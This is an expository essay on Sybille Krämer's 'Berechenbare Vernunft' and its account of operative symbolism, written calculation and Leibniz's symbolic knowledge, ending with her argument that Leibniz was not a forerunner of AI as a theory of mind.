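# Sybille Krämer's "Berechenbare Vernunft" (1991): calculation and reason in the seventeenth century

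## The book and its distinction between two uses of symbols

*Berechenbare Vernunft* (1991), in English "Calculable Reason", is a book by the German philosopher Sybille Krämer on early modern mathematics and rationalism, the philosophical movement that relied on reason more than the senses for secure knowledge. The book describes how European mathematicians learned, between the fifteenth and seventeenth centuries, to calculate with written signs without attending to what the signs mean. Krämer argues that René Descartes and, above all, Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz built a theory of knowledge on that practice.

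Krämer was professor of philosophy at the Freie Universität Berlin until 2018 and then became a senior professor at Leuphana University Lüneburg. The author's note to her essay *Roots and Media of Computational Power* lists rationalism, the philosophy of language and images, and media theory among her fields.

The book is a shortened version of the thesis Krämer wrote in Düsseldorf in 1988 for her habilitation, the German second doctorate. The thesis was titled "Operativer Symbolismus", after the book's main concept. De Gruyter published *Berechenbare Vernunft* in June 1991, at 431 pages. It opens with a prologue of about eighty pages on Greek mathematics. About seventy pages follow on early modern mathematics, from written arithmetic to the infinitesimal calculus, and then more than two hundred on the theory of knowledge, about sixty of them on Descartes and the rest on Leibniz. Krämer also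 published *Symbolische Maschinen* ("Symbolic Machines"), a historical outline of the idea of formalization, in 1988. She later condensed the argument of *Berechenbare Vernunft* in two articles, one in German (1992) and one in English (1996).

### Calculus, interpretation and symbolic machine

Krämer uses "calculus" to mean any system for producing and transforming strings of signs by rules, which includes written arithmetic as well as the infinitesimal calculus. Her 1992 article, published in Polish as *Poznanie symboliczne u Leibniza* (2024), lists the components of such a system: a limited stock of basic signs, rules for joining them into formulas, and rules for transforming one formula into another, the simplest of which is substitution.

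An interpretation assigns objects or meanings to the signs. A person can apply the rules without one, but then the result is not about anything. According to Krämer (1996), in *Mind, Symbolism, Formalism*, a calculus becomes useful when its interpretation connects signs and objects so that the formulas the rules permit correspond to true sentences about the objects. A person can then solve a problem about the objects by manipulating the signs. Krämer calls a calculus used this way a symbolic machine. "Machine" refers to the procedure, which either a clerk with a pencil or a device with gears can run.

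Two further terms describe how people understand their own use of symbols. Ontological symbolism is the view that a symbol stands for an object that exists independently of it, so that working with symbols is working with those objects. On this view, a rule for symbols can only be a rule about the objects, and an expression without an object has no place in a calculation. Krämer concludes that formalism cannot arise under this view. Operative symbolism is the use of symbols under rules that do not depend on what the symbols mean, so the same system can be interpreted in several ways.

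Krämer calls both of these "idealized categories". She claims that ontological symbolism prevailed in Greek antiquity, even in mathematics, and that operative symbolism increasingly prevailed from the fifteenth century on. Because her claim is about which use prevailed, a single Greek counterexample does not refute it, but this also makes it harder to test than a claim about which uses existed.

### One multiplication on a board and on paper

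A medieval reckoner could work out 27 × 14 with loose counters on a board marked with lines for ones, tens and hundreds. (Many boards also had spaces for fives, which are left out here.) To multiply 27 by ten, he lays out the counters for 27 one line higher. To multiply it by four, he lays out 27 four times on the original lines. Then he combines the counters on each line and exchanges every ten for one on the next line up.

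| State of the board | Hundreds | Tens | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 taken ten times | 2 | 7 | empty |
| 27 taken four times | empty | 8 | 28 |
| Pushed together | 2 | 15 | 28 |
| Twenty ones exchanged for two tens | 2 | 17 | 8 |
| Ten tens exchanged for one hundred | 3 | 7 | 8 |

Once the reckoner pushes the counters together, their total value stays at 378. He reads off the result and may write it down as CCCLXXVIII, but the numerals only record the number he calculated with the counters.

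On paper the same problem looks like this:

```
    27
  × 14
  ----
   108
   27
  ----
   378
```

To multiply 27 by 14, the reckoner looks up 4 times 7 in the multiplication table, finds 28, writes 8 and carries the 2. He then looks up 4 times 2, finds 8, and adds the 2 to get 10, so the first row reads 108. Multiplying by the 1 of 14 gives 27, which he writes one place further left. He then adds the columns from right to left, getting 8, then 7 from 0 and 7, then 3 from 1 and 2, so the result is 378.

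In a written calculation, the meaning of the symbols matters only at the start and the end. Someone has to decide that a question about 27 crates at 14 florins each calls for multiplication, and then read the result, 378, as florins. The steps between require only telling ten shapes apart, keeping to the columns and remembering the tables. The Hamburg mathematician Ernst Kleinert (2007), in *Mathematik, Schrift und Kalkül*, makes the same observation about adding up the costs of a journey. While adding, one forgets the currency and nearly everything about numbers except which two signs give which third and when to carry. He remarks that if this forgetting were not permissible, nobody could understand how machines add. He also explains that Roman numerals are poorly suited to calculation because, although they build on ten, the shapes of C and M don't show that they are powers of X, and there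 is no zero.

The 0 in 108 holds the tens place, so that the 1 counts as a hundred, and adding it to the 7 below leaves the 7 unchanged. Someone who knows this can do the sum without deciding whether zero is a number. The Greek definition of a number, which Euclid gave as a multitude composed of units, excludes zero and even one, as *Semiotische Analyse*, a chapter of a dissertation from the Freie Universität Berlin, points out. Ptolemy used a sign for gaps in his tables. Indian mathematicians went further, and in 628 the astronomer Brahmagupta set out rules for calculating with zero. People could use these rules without agreeing on what zero stood for. Krämer and the art historian Horst Bredekamp (2013), in *Culture, Technology, Cultural Techniques*, describe calculation as a "mechanism of forgetting" and connect this with the spread of arithmetic with Indian numerals from clerics and scholars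 to merchants and ordinary schools.

In the book, Krämer classes reckoning on the counting board as a non-formal technique, although exchanging ten counters for one is as mechanical as carrying a digit and can be done just as thoughtlessly. So mechanical procedure alone can't be what distinguishes written calculation from the board. In *Symbolische Maschinen*, as quoted in *Semiotische Analyse*, Krämer sets three conditions for a formal description: the symbols must be written, their use must follow a fixed scheme, and it must be free of interpretation. Reckoning on the board follows a fixed scheme but isn't written. The board also shows seven as seven counters, whereas the shape of the numeral 7 has nothing to do with the quantity. On paper, Krämer notes, the same numerals both represent the numbers and serve as the instrument for operating with them.

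### What changes when a practice becomes a calculus

Krämer opens the book's account of early modern mathematics with three theses about calculi, one of which is that constructing a calculus is separate from interpreting it. One can fix the rules before deciding what the signs stand for, which is why the multiplication above works equally well for crates, florins and days. But Kleinert, who depicts the process as removing meaning, calculating and then restoring meaning, stresses that the last step succeeds only where the rules for the signs match the laws of the things. Every calculus is therefore "regional", meaning that it fits a certain class of objects and certain operations on them. Kleinert thinks that saying the rules "reflect" the laws restates the question of why they match without answering it.

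Krämer also holds that languages become techniques. Unlike alphabetic writing, a formula does not record speech. Krämer observes that a reader can spell it out, but nobody can hold a conversation in it. She treats this kind of writing as an invention that operative symbolism required, and she dates its rise to written reckoning in the fifteenth century and symbolic algebra in the sixteenth. This dating is open to objection because, according to *Semiotische Analyse*, the emancipation of writing from speech was not a historical event. People used writing from its beginnings for purposes other than recording speech, including for numerals. Krämer can still make the narrower and more plausible claim that calculating in such writing on a large scale was new.

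The remaining thesis is that signs become objects that can be handled. A sign on paper is a physical mark with a position, and a person calculating can copy, move or replace it. Krämer explains that only its position in the configuration then matters, not its individual shape. If everyone agreed to write a star instead of 7, the sums would come out the same.

### From pebbles to letters

The prologue begins with the Pythagoreans, followers of the Greek philosopher Pythagoras, who did not yet separate a sign from the thing it stands for. They laid out numbers as pebbles. A row that divides into two equal rows is an even number. Placing three pebbles around one, and then five around those, makes a square of nine, which shows that 1 + 3 + 5 = 3². In her chapter heading, Krämer calls this a magical identity of symbol and symbolized, and the phrase fits because a heap of nine pebbles is itself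 nine.

The discovery of incommensurable lengths broke this identity. Suppose some unit fits exactly p times into the diagonal of a square and q times into its side, where p and q have no common factor. By Pythagoras's theorem p² = 2q², so p is even and equals some 2r. Then q² = 2r², so q is even too, which contradicts the assumption that p and q have no common factor. No unit can therefore measure both lengths exactly. Neither pebbles nor a drawing can show this, since in a drawing some small enough unit always seems to fit. The drawn square now had to stand for something other than itself, and Krämer links the discovery to the origin of purely symbolic proof.

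In Krämer's account, Plato justified this difference between symbol and object philosophically. He says in a well-known passage of the *Republic* that geometers draw visible squares and diagonals but reason about the square itself. In this developed form of ontological symbolism, the sign is both distinct from the thing and subordinate to it, because the true object exists whether or not anyone draws it.

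The book devotes a chapter to whether the Greeks nevertheless used symbols formally, under the disputed label "geometric algebra". Historians applied that label to Greek theorems about lines and areas that look like algebra in geometric form. Euclid proves, for instance, that if one cuts a line in two, the square on the whole equals the squares on the parts plus twice the rectangle they form. A modern reader recognizes (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b² and may want to credit Euclid with the formula.

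By Krämer's own criterion, Greek geometry is not an operative system, however well its theorems translate into algebra, because the meaning of its signs determined which operations were allowed. The product of two lines was a rectangle, and the product of three was a solid. *Semiotische Analyse* explains that an expression such as x⁴ was inadmissible because the product of four lines corresponds to no figure.

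Other Greek cases fit the distinction less well. Diophantus of Alexandria used written signs for unknown numbers and their powers, and he solved equations up to the fourth degree without regard to geometric figures. Aristotle used letters as variables in his logic. In *Symbolische Maschinen* Krämer calls Aristotle's logic formal but not "formalistic", because checking a derivation in it still requires attention to what the expressions mean. This is a third position between symbols tied to particular objects and symbols free of all objects, and *Semiotische Analyse* accordingly uses three stages instead of two. The distinction between ontological and operative symbolism describes Greek geometry well but Diophantus only in part, so it is best taken as naming the ends of a scale.

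The algebra of the French mathematician François Viète is a modern example of the same thing. Earlier algebraists mostly explained their methods in words and demonstrated them on particular numbers. At the end of the sixteenth century, Viète used letters for the given quantities as well as the unknown ones, which made it possible to write down a general rule. In today's notation, x² + ax + b = 0 becomes (x + a/2)² = a²/4 − b, and this transformation works for every a and b. As with the multiplication, one can carry out the steps without considering what the symbols mean. Yet geometry still limited what Viète could write, because he kept the Greek rule of homogeneity, which allows areas to be added to areas but never to lines.

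Descartes removed that restriction in his *Géométrie* of 1637, the founding work of analytic geometry. He chose a line as the unit and defined the product of two lines a and b as the line x for which 1 : a = b : x. The product of lines of 3 and 4 units is then a line of 12 units, where a Greek geometer would have seen a rectangle, and a fourth power is also a line. Geometers could now use equations to work with figures. As Krämer put it in *Symbolische Maschinen*, the question of whether one can construct a figure became the question of whether one can compute the corresponding equation.

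Krämer and Bredekamp trace almost all the major mathematical advances of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries to the model of decimal arithmetic. Viète did extend to letters what reckoners did with digits, but the claim that decimal arithmetic caused these advances is less secure. Diophantus had symbols for unknowns without decimal numerals, and Viète, as Krämer herself shows in her chapter on him, took up and reinterpreted the analysis of the ancients.

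A mathematician could calculate in this way without approving of it as a philosopher. Krämer reads Descartes as still requiring, in the *Regulae*, that anyone who operates with symbols keep the symbolized objects constantly in view, a requirement that Leibniz dropped. The *Regulae* are Descartes's unfinished rules for directing the mind, on which he worked until about 1628.

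## Leibniz's symbolic knowledge: reaching truth by correct calculation

Descartes based certainty on perceiving things clearly and distinctly, so he expected anyone working with symbols to keep the objects in view. Leibniz found this standard too vague to apply. According to *Demostración leibniziana de las fórmulas numéricas* (Viñuela, 2010), he compared Descartes's rules of method to an alchemist's instruction to take what you should and do what you should. He also objected that Descartes appealed to his own experience of clarity without showing how others could have it. A written calculation avoids this problem because other people can check it line by line.

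Krämer adds that Leibniz thought people have to reason with signs that represent things, because things have infinitely many attributes and a finite mind cannot grasp them all. Descartes's requirement would then forbid most human reasoning.

### Blind or symbolic thought

The main text is Leibniz's 1684 essay *Meditations on Knowledge, Truth and Ideas*, in Jonathan Bennett's English translation (2004). Leibniz sorts knowledge by how far a person can analyse a concept. Most people can recognize red without being able to list its distinguishing marks, whereas an assayer can list the marks he tests for to identify gold. His knowledge would be "adequate" if he could also analyse each of those marks, and their marks in turn, to the end. Leibniz does not know whether humans ever get that far, though he thinks their knowledge of numbers comes close.

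Even someone who has a full analysis of a concept can rarely hold all of it in mind at once. Leibniz's example is the chiliagon, a polygon with a thousand equal sides. A person thinking about it uses the words "side", "equal" and "thousand" without working through what they mean, trusting that he could explain them if asked. Leibniz calls this blind or symbolic thought (*cogitatio caeca vel symbolica*) and finds it in algebra, arithmetic and almost everywhere else. Its opposite is intuitive knowledge, in which a person holds all the components of a concept in mind at once.

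A contradiction can go unnoticed among the unexamined components. Suppose a wheel turns with "the fastest motion" and someone lengthens a spoke beyond the rim. The end of the spoke then moves faster than the rim, so the rim's motion wasn't the fastest. People understand the phrase although nothing can correspond to it. Descartes argues that God exists because existence belongs to the definition of a most perfect being. Leibniz objects on the same grounds that this proves only that God exists if such a being is possible.

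In her 1992 article "Symbolische Erkenntnis bei Leibniz" ("Symbolic Cognition in Leibniz"), Krämer claims that only God has intuitive knowledge, and she leaves the proof to a later publication. But Leibniz allows humans some intuitive knowledge in his 1684 essay. He writes that people can know a clear concept without components only by intuition, and he treats the intuition of complex concepts as a matter of degree. Krämer's argument needs only the weaker claim that people depend on signs when they reason about anything complex, and the essay supports that claim well.

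### How truth becomes correctness

Krämer identifies three marks of blind thought. Language serves as an instrument of thinking, people handle the signs of a calculus without interpreting them, and the signs help produce the objects of knowledge instead of merely depicting them.

Krämer compares Leibniz with Thomas Hobbes and John Locke to show what is new in treating language as an instrument. Hobbes and Locke thought that signs help people remember and communicate, but that thinking is an inner process that could go on without them. Leibniz, by contrast, wrote that all our reasoning is nothing but connecting and substituting characters. He used "characters" to mean visible, written signs, which stay in place while someone works on them.

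Leibniz's infinitesimal calculus illustrates how one can work with signs without interpreting them. His contemporaries disputed whether infinitely small quantities exist, and Leibniz answered that the correctness of the calculation does not depend on whether they do. The rule d(xy) = x dy + y dx turns d(x²) into 2x dx whether a mathematician believes in infinitely small quantities or considers them useful fictions.

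A row of marks on paper, once interpreted, is also a sentence about something else. For Krämer, the core of Leibniz's method is replacing mental work on the sentence with operations on the marks. If the rules suit the objects and the premises are true, a result is true whenever each step follows the rules, so a person can settle a question of truth by checking that the calculation is correct. Leibniz called such checks palpable criteria of truth and remarked that exposing a false theorem in mathematics takes only ink and paper.

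Leibniz recognized that the reduction is conditional. In the 1684 essay he cites correct calculation as an example of an argument that reaches its conclusion through its form, but adds that if someone merely assumes the premises, the conclusion is hypothetical too. Kleinert's condition that the rules match the objects must also hold, and calculation cannot show that it does.

### Proving that two and two are four

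Leibniz's best-known example of such a derivation is in the *New Essays*, his reply to Locke in dialogue form, which was published only in 1765. Locke had argued that nobody needs a principle to know that two and two are four, because this is self-evident. Leibniz's spokesman replies that one can prove it. He defines two as one and one, three as two and one, and four as three and one. His only axiom is that substituting equals for equals preserves an equality.

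| Line | Justification |
|---|---|
| 2 + 2 | the sum in question |
| 2 + 1 + 1 | the definition of two, applied to the second 2 |
| 3 + 1 | the definition of three, applied to 2 + 1 |
| 4 | the definition of four |

The logician Gottlob Frege approved of defining each number from the one before. Viñuela reports that Frege saw no better way to give someone a number like 437986, which nobody can picture. But Frege found a gap between the second and third lines of the proof. Replacing the second 2 produces 2 + (1 + 1), while the definition of three applies to (2 + 1) + 1. To get from the first expression to the second, Leibniz needs the associative law, a + (b + c) = (a + b) + c, which is neither among his definitions nor an instance of his axiom.

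Viñuela defends Leibniz by pointing out that he wanted to refute Locke, not write out a complete proof, and that the braces he drew around parts of the sum show the regrouping without stating the law. This explains the omission, but the proof is still incomplete by the standard Leibniz set in 1684, that a sound argument should omit no necessary premise.

Krämer adopts a different reply, one made by Hans Burkhardt, who published a study of Leibniz's logic and theory of signs in 1980. Burkhardt holds that the critics mistook a strictly formal, logical proof for an arithmetical one. Krämer points out that Leibniz switches from number words to numerals in the proof, and that elsewhere he states the rule he is using, which is that a formula and a letter equivalent to it may replace each other. On this reading, the lines of the proof are strings of signs. The string 2 + 1 + 1 contains the string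 2 + 1, which the rule allows Leibniz to replace with 3, and there are no brackets to move.

This describes the derivation correctly and completely, but the same kind of replacement can give a wrong answer. Suppose someone defines 2 as 3 − 1 and wants to calculate 5 − 2. Replacing the 2 gives 5 − 3 − 1, which is 1, although the correct answer is 3. Replacing strings without regard to brackets is safe for addition because addition is associative, but subtraction is not. Burkhardt's reply therefore only moves the gap from the calculus to its interpretation. The calculus can do without Frege's law, but anyone who wants to conclude that two things and two things make four things needs the law to justify the interpretation. Later mathematicians easily closed the gap by including a + (b + 1) = (a + b) + 1 in the definition of addition.

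Henri Poincaré accepted that the proof was purely analytic and thought less of it for that reason. He called it a verification, because the conclusion only restates the premises in other signs, whereas a real mathematical proof reaches something more general. Viñuela answers that Leibniz intended this restatement, to show that the equation reduces to identities. Poincaré is still right that no series of such sums proves a law for all numbers.

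### One set of letters, several subjects

Leibniz regarded algebra as only one example of a general art of signs. In a passage Krämer relies on, he explains that letters produce algebra if they stand for magnitudes or numbers, a geometrical calculus if they stand for points, and a part of logic if they stand for terms. She takes this as evidence that he separated the rules from their interpretation. But Leibniz writes in the same passage that the calculus with points would be entirely different from algebra. All three subjects combine letters, but only some of the rules carry over from one to another.

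| | Numbers | Points | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | the product of A and B | the distance between A and B | the combined concept, such as "rational animal" |
| AB = BA | true | true | true |
| AA = A | false for 3, since 3 × 3 = 9 | meaningless, since a distance is not a point | true, since "animal animal" is just "animal" |

His logical calculi of about 1686 are better evidence, because in them one set of rules has several readings. Leibniz writes "every A is B" as A = AB. If A is "human" and B is "animal", the equation can mean that the concept "human" already contains the concept "animal", so adding "animal" to it changes nothing. It can also mean that the class of humans is the same as the class of things that are both human and animal.

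A traditional syllogism then becomes a calculation. Let A be human, B animal and C mortal. The premises are A = AB and B = BC. Replacing B in the first premise with BC gives A = ABC. Replacing AB with A then gives A = AC, which means that every human is mortal. The steps are correct whether the letters stand for concepts or classes. As with 2 + 2, leaving out the brackets does not affect the result, because combining concepts and combining classes are both associative.

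### Does a rule for producing something show that it is possible?

Because blind thought can conceal a contradiction, Leibniz needed a way to tell whether a concept is possible. He distinguished a nominal definition, which only lists enough marks to tell a thing from others, from a real definition, which shows that the thing is possible. A causal definition does this by explaining how to produce the thing. Marenghi (2018), in *El conocimiento simbólico en Gottfried Leibniz*, illustrates the difference with the circle. Defining it as a figure whose boundary is everywhere equally far from the centre leaves open whether such a figure can exist, while defining it as the figure produced by rotating a line segment about one end shows that it can.

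The same procedure shows that there is no largest circle, since one can always lengthen the segment. Leibniz's favourite example of a contradictory expression, the "largest number", fails in a similar way. Two is one and one, three is two and one, and adding one to any number gives another, so the procedure never reaches a last number.

Aron Gurwitsch and a few other scholars took Leibniz to mean that a real definition constructs the object. Krämer replies with the unusual interpretation that the procedures in these examples produce signs, such as the drawn circle or the numerals in the proof that 2 + 2 = 4. Leibniz distinguished the drawn circle from the true circle that geometry is about. Krämer concludes that, for Leibniz, an expression has a possible object if a calculus can produce the expression by rule.

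The example of the "largest number" does not decide between these readings. If n were the largest number, n + 1 would be larger, which is a contradiction about numbers whether or not anyone writes numerals. Krämer's criterion is also too permissive as it stands. A rule that forms fractions by writing one numeral over another produces 1/0 as readily as 1/2, but no number multiplied by 0 gives 1. Frege's own system is a more serious example. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Logic, Theorem, and Foundations for Arithmetic* recounts, he added an axiom that he took to be a law of logic, and the resulting system was inconsistent because of Russell's paradox. In that system one can form the class of all classes that are not members of themselves, and this class is a member of itself exactly if it is not.

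A defender of Leibniz could add the requirement that a causal definition produce each object from objects already available, as 3 is produced from 2 and 1. Russell's class does not meet this condition. But then one has to know that the producing step is always possible, and the calculus does not supply that knowledge. Viñuela cites a passage in the *New Essays* where Leibniz says that a definition of a number contains a hidden assertion that the number is possible, which people know by intuition. Viñuela therefore denies that Leibniz was a pure formalist. Leibniz also allowed possibility to be established without calculus, since whatever exists is possible.

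So producing something by rule guarantees its possibility only if the rules themselves are free of contradiction and the signs match the objects.

### Do the signs mirror objects or constitute them?

Krämer's claim that signs help to constitute the objects of knowledge depends on what Leibniz meant by "expression". He said that one thing expresses another if a constant rule connects what can be said of the one with what can be said of the other. He liked examples from projection. When a lamp casts the shadow of a round hoop as an ellipse, each point of the hoop has its own point in the shadow, so the ellipse expresses the circle even though their shapes differ.

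Krämer disputes the assumption, made by many interpreters of Leibniz, that objects come before the signs that express them, as a hoop comes before its shadow. She argues that human knowers cannot step outside the relation between signs and things to compare the two, as an observer can compare the hoop with its shadow, because they have no access to a thing without some representation of it. As she reads the manuscript *Quid sit idea* ("What Is an Idea?"), people have the idea of a thing only once they manage to present it through signs. They can therefore know things only as what symbolic representations refer to.

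Marenghi draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same manuscript. He takes Leibniz to hold that ideas are dispositions God has placed in the mind, which exist before anyone thinks of them. A drawing, a verbal definition and the equation (x − a)² + (y − b)² = r² correspond to one another because they all express the same idea of the circle, each from a different perspective. On this reading, language, thought and reality share a structure because God made both the things and the mind.

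Adam Matysiak, who translated the 1992 article into Polish, sides with Krämer. In *Sybille Krämer, Poznanie symboliczne u Leibniza* (2024), he argues that she shows Leibniz's account of signs can do without a theory of what exists, rather than proposing a rival theory. He contrasts her with Stanisław Cichowicz, who treats expression and representation as interchangeable and arrives at an ontological account, and with Heinrich Scholz, for whom the rules of calculation still reflect an order in reality. Matysiak also uses her reading to explain why Antoine Arnauld misunderstood Leibniz. In August 1687 Arnauld, a theologian and logician, wrote to Leibniz that if expressing was neither thought nor knowledge, he did not know what it could be. According to Matysiak, Arnauld took for granted in his logic that ordinary language fits the world, an assumption Leibniz had given up.

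The dispute looks less stark if one separates the claim that people can reason about complex objects only through signs from the claim that the objects themselves depend on signs. Leibniz's texts support the first claim but not the second. Hobbes thought truths were arbitrary because they rest on definitions, and Leibniz replied that we do not decide whether a definition is real. Matysiak's defence fits the first claim, but Krämer's statement that symbols "produce" their objects suggests the second, stronger one.

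Matysiak associates with Krämer the view that the structures of language are secondary to those of the calculus. He also notes that the Leibniz scholar Hans Poser disputed the closely related claim that, for Leibniz, the conditions under which ordinary sentences are true are secondary to the conditions for correctness in a logical calculus. If Poser is right, calculation lets Leibniz make some reasoning more exact, but the truth of ordinary sentences does not depend on the calculus.

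### A calculus for all knowledge

Leibniz hoped to extend the method far beyond mathematics. The characteristica universalis was to be a written language whose signs express concepts as exactly as numerals express numbers, and the calculus ratiocinator was to supply the rules for reasoning in it. According to Viñuela, Leibniz expected this instrument to strengthen the mind more than the telescope and microscope had strengthened the eye. In Krämer's summary, such a calculus would mechanically derive all true sentences and decide whether any given sentence is true, and every error of reasoning would be an error of calculation.

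In 1679 Leibniz tried out the idea by assigning numbers to concepts. If "animal" is 2 and "rational" is 3, then "human", defined as rational animal, is 6. "Every human is an animal" is true because 2 divides 6. For "some" sentences he at first required that one of the two numbers divide the other. By this test some rational beings are human, since 3 divides 6. Because all humans are animals, it follows that some rational beings are animals. But neither 2 nor 3 divides the other, so this valid conclusion fails the test. The arithmetic was correct, but the rule did not match the relations between the concepts. Leibniz noticed the failure and went on to use pairs of numbers.

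Leibniz never completed the universal language, but he made considerable progress in logic. The algebra of concepts in his drafts is provably equivalent to the algebra of sets that George Boole developed in the nineteenth century, and he also found some basic laws for "all" and "some". He had lasting difficulty with negation. For instance, he had to work out that although it is false that every animal is non-human, it doesn't follow that every animal is human. Few people could build on this work. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz*, he published none of his drafts of a universal calculus, and most of his logical fragments became generally accessible only with Louis Couturat's edition in the early twentieth century.

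Krämer holds that Kurt Gödel, Alonzo Church and Stephen Kleene showed a universal calculus to be logically impossible. In *Leibniz on symbolism as a cognitive instrument* (2016), she names only Gödel as having shown that the Leibnizian programme is impossible. The theorems exclude something more specific. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem of 1931, in the form J. Barkley Rosser gave it in 1936, a consistent formal system with mechanically recognizable axioms and a modest amount of arithmetic leaves some arithmetical sentence neither provable nor refutable. No such system can therefore derive every truth of arithmetic, let alone every truth. Church proved in 1936 that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every formula of first-order logic (roughly, the logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not"), whether it is valid.

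Gödel's second theorem also bears on causal definition. A consistent system of the usual kind that contains enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so the assurance that its rules produce no contradictions has to come from outside the system.

None of these results rules out a universal notation or what Krämer calls local calculi, which cover a limited range of objects. Elementary geometry and the arithmetic of whole numbers with addition but without multiplication each have a mechanical procedure that decides every sentence. Proofs can also still be checked mechanically, even in systems where no procedure can decide which sentences have proofs. If every line of a finished proof cites its rule, a person or a program can compare each line with the rule and find out in a finite number of steps whether the proof is correct.

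## Calculation as a norm for reasoning, not a model of the mind

In her 1996 article, Krämer rejects the view that Leibniz was a forerunner of AI. Writers on AI often present him as one because he wanted to turn reasoning into calculation and built a calculating machine. As examples, she cites two books from 1985, a history of cognitive science by the psychologist Howard Gardner and *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* by the philosopher John Haugeland. On the view she rejects, Leibniz's characteristica universalis was an early version of a hypothesis that the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon put forward in 1976, that being a physical symbol system (roughly, a machine that stores and transforms structures of symbols) is necessary and sufficient for intelligent behaviour. On the same view, Leibniz anticipated the computational theory of mind, the thesis that thinking consists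 in computation over mental representations. Krämer had already addressed the subject in German in *Rationalismus und Künstliche Intelligenz* (1993), subtitled "On Correcting a Misunderstanding".

### Two versions of AI

Krämer's answer depends on what one means by AI. In what Krämer calls the excessive version, AI is research on the human mind. This version holds that human thinking consists of formal procedures and that a computer carries out formal procedures, so the computer shows how the mind works. In the modest version, AI builds physical machines that run symbolic machines, the calculi that people used to work through by hand.

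Krämer links Leibniz only to the modest version. He recommended calculi as instruments of knowledge, and he began to see that a device can in principle perform any fully formalized intellectual activity. He designed a machine for the four basic operations of arithmetic and outlined another for binary numbers, which use only the digits 0 and 1.

Krämer draws the contrast more sharply in *Eine weitere kopernikanische Wende* ("Another Copernican Turn?"), an essay for a 1992 symposium of the Association of German Engineers (VDI). She argues that AI as a technology continues the rationalist theory of knowledge almost seamlessly, but that as a theory of the mind it subverts rationalism, because it drops the assumption that a mind belongs to a self-conscious person. In this respect she groups AI with Nietzsche, Freud and Heidegger, who criticized the central place that earlier philosophy had given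 to the conscious subject.

The 1996 article supports this position with the following argument:

1. A calculus prescribes how people should proceed if they want reliable knowledge. It does not describe what happens in them when they think.
2. Leibniz denied that a mechanism can explain perception or consciousness, so he could not have used a machine as a model of the mind.
3. Formal procedures belong to what Leibniz called essence, the abstract nature of a possible thing. A mind exists, and whatever exists is an individual.
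4. Anyone who infers from the procedure to the workings of the mind therefore makes a category mistake, because they ascribe to a concrete individual something that belongs only to an abstraction.

Krämer sees a tradition running from the medieval philosopher Ramon Llull through Leibniz to Boole, Frege, the young Wittgenstein and Rudolf Carnap. These thinkers assumed that algorithms can make rational thinking explicit, that all knowledge can take the form of sentences, and that differences of meaning correspond to differences in the form of expressions. In her view, none of them thought that such procedures actually take place in the mind, and Alan Turing was the first to think so.

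### A norm that people can break

Leibniz's descriptions of his project fit the claim that he meant it as a norm, since people who already thought by calculating correctly would not need the guidance he describes. He wrote that a mechanical thread must guide the human intellect because the intellect is weak. In a 1675 letter to Henry Oldenburg, the secretary of the Royal Society, he promised that his general algebra would keep people from making mistakes even if they wanted to, since the truth would appear on paper as if a machine had printed it. Meier-Oeser (1993) quotes both passages in *Die Entlastung von der Mühsamkeit des Denkens* ("Relief from the Toil of Thinking").

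Krämer also argues from what rationalists meant by a mind. According to Descartes, the understanding supplies ideas and the will accepts or rejects them. People err when the will assents to an idea that is not clear and distinct, and Descartes compares such error to sin. Krämer concludes that for him a mind must belong to someone who can answer for their judgements. In the symposium's proceedings, VDI's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (1994), she adds an argument from Wittgenstein. To follow a rule, one must be able to recognize it as valid and, if necessary, break or change it. A clerk who carries a 2 can ask whether he was right to do so, which a cogwheel cannot do. She therefore denies that an algorithm is still a rule in this sense.

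However, a mind could work by computation and still make mistakes. Some schoolchildren subtract 37 from 52 by taking the smaller digit from the larger in each column, and get 25 instead of 15. They follow their procedure exactly, and a program using the same procedure would make the same mistake. A computational theory of mind can therefore explain bad reasoning as the result of following a faulty procedure. The distinction between norm and description shows what Leibniz wanted a calculus for, but not how he thought the mind works.

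### Reasoning as reckoning

Hobbes described reasoning as calculation long before Turing. In *Leviathan* (1651) he wrote that reason is nothing but reckoning, meaning the adding and subtracting of the consequences of names. In *De Corpore* (1655) he extended this to silent thought. In his example, someone sees a thing in the distance and has the idea of a body. As it comes closer, he sees it move by itself and adds the idea of something animate. Then he hears it speak and adds the idea of reason. Together these make up the idea of a human being.

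At the age of twenty, Leibniz wrote in his *Dissertation on the Art of Combinations* (1666) that Hobbes was right to call everything our mind does a computation, and he compared the signs plus and minus with the words "is" and "is not". This is a statement about how the mind works, so it contradicts Krämer's claim that Leibniz never treated calculation as a mental process. Levin (2022), in *Produire l'inconnu* ("Producing the Unknown"), even regards Leibniz's lifelong work on logic as a development of Hobbes's view. Krämer's 1996 article does not mention Hobbes, although it cites Haugeland, who calls Hobbes the grandfather of AI.

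A defender of Krämer can reply that Hobbes gave no procedure. He did not explain how to add "animate" to "body" in a way that a machine could carry out, or what to do when two ideas conflict, whereas Turing specified the steps. The defender can then keep a narrower claim about Turing, but must concede that the idea of inner calculation predates him.

Leibniz's later statement that all our reasoning consists in connecting and substituting characters also sounds like a description of how people think. Meier-Oeser considers it fundamental to modern cognitive science and the theory of AI. Krämer can answer that "characters" are visible marks, so the statement is about reasoning on paper, not in the head. But blind thought includes thinking in words without writing them down, so Leibniz did describe human thinking as thinking with signs. He did not say that people ordinarily transform these signs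 by the rules of a calculus. He wanted to introduce such rules because ordinary language lacks them.

In the 1994 proceedings, Krämer comes close to such a description herself. She remarks that multiplying 7777 by 8888 in one's head would be a kind of acrobatics, and that language, writing and pictures have always shaped human thinking. On this account, operations with external symbols are part of how people think, so external technique and the mind are less sharply separated than she suggests in her 1996 article.

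### The mill

In section 17 of the *Monadology* (1714), Leibniz asks the reader to imagine a machine that can think, feel and perceive, enlarged in proportion until a visitor can walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find parts that push one another, but nothing that explains a perception. Leibniz concludes that one must look for perception in a simple substance, a thing without parts, and not in a machine.

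Krämer treats Leibniz's mill argument as one about "consciousness or perception", but Leibniz distinguishes the two a few paragraphs earlier. By perception he means any state in which a simple substance represents many things at once, and he thinks that many perceptions are unconscious. The argument is therefore about representation in general, which makes it more relevant to the computational theory of mind than an argument about consciousness alone would be.

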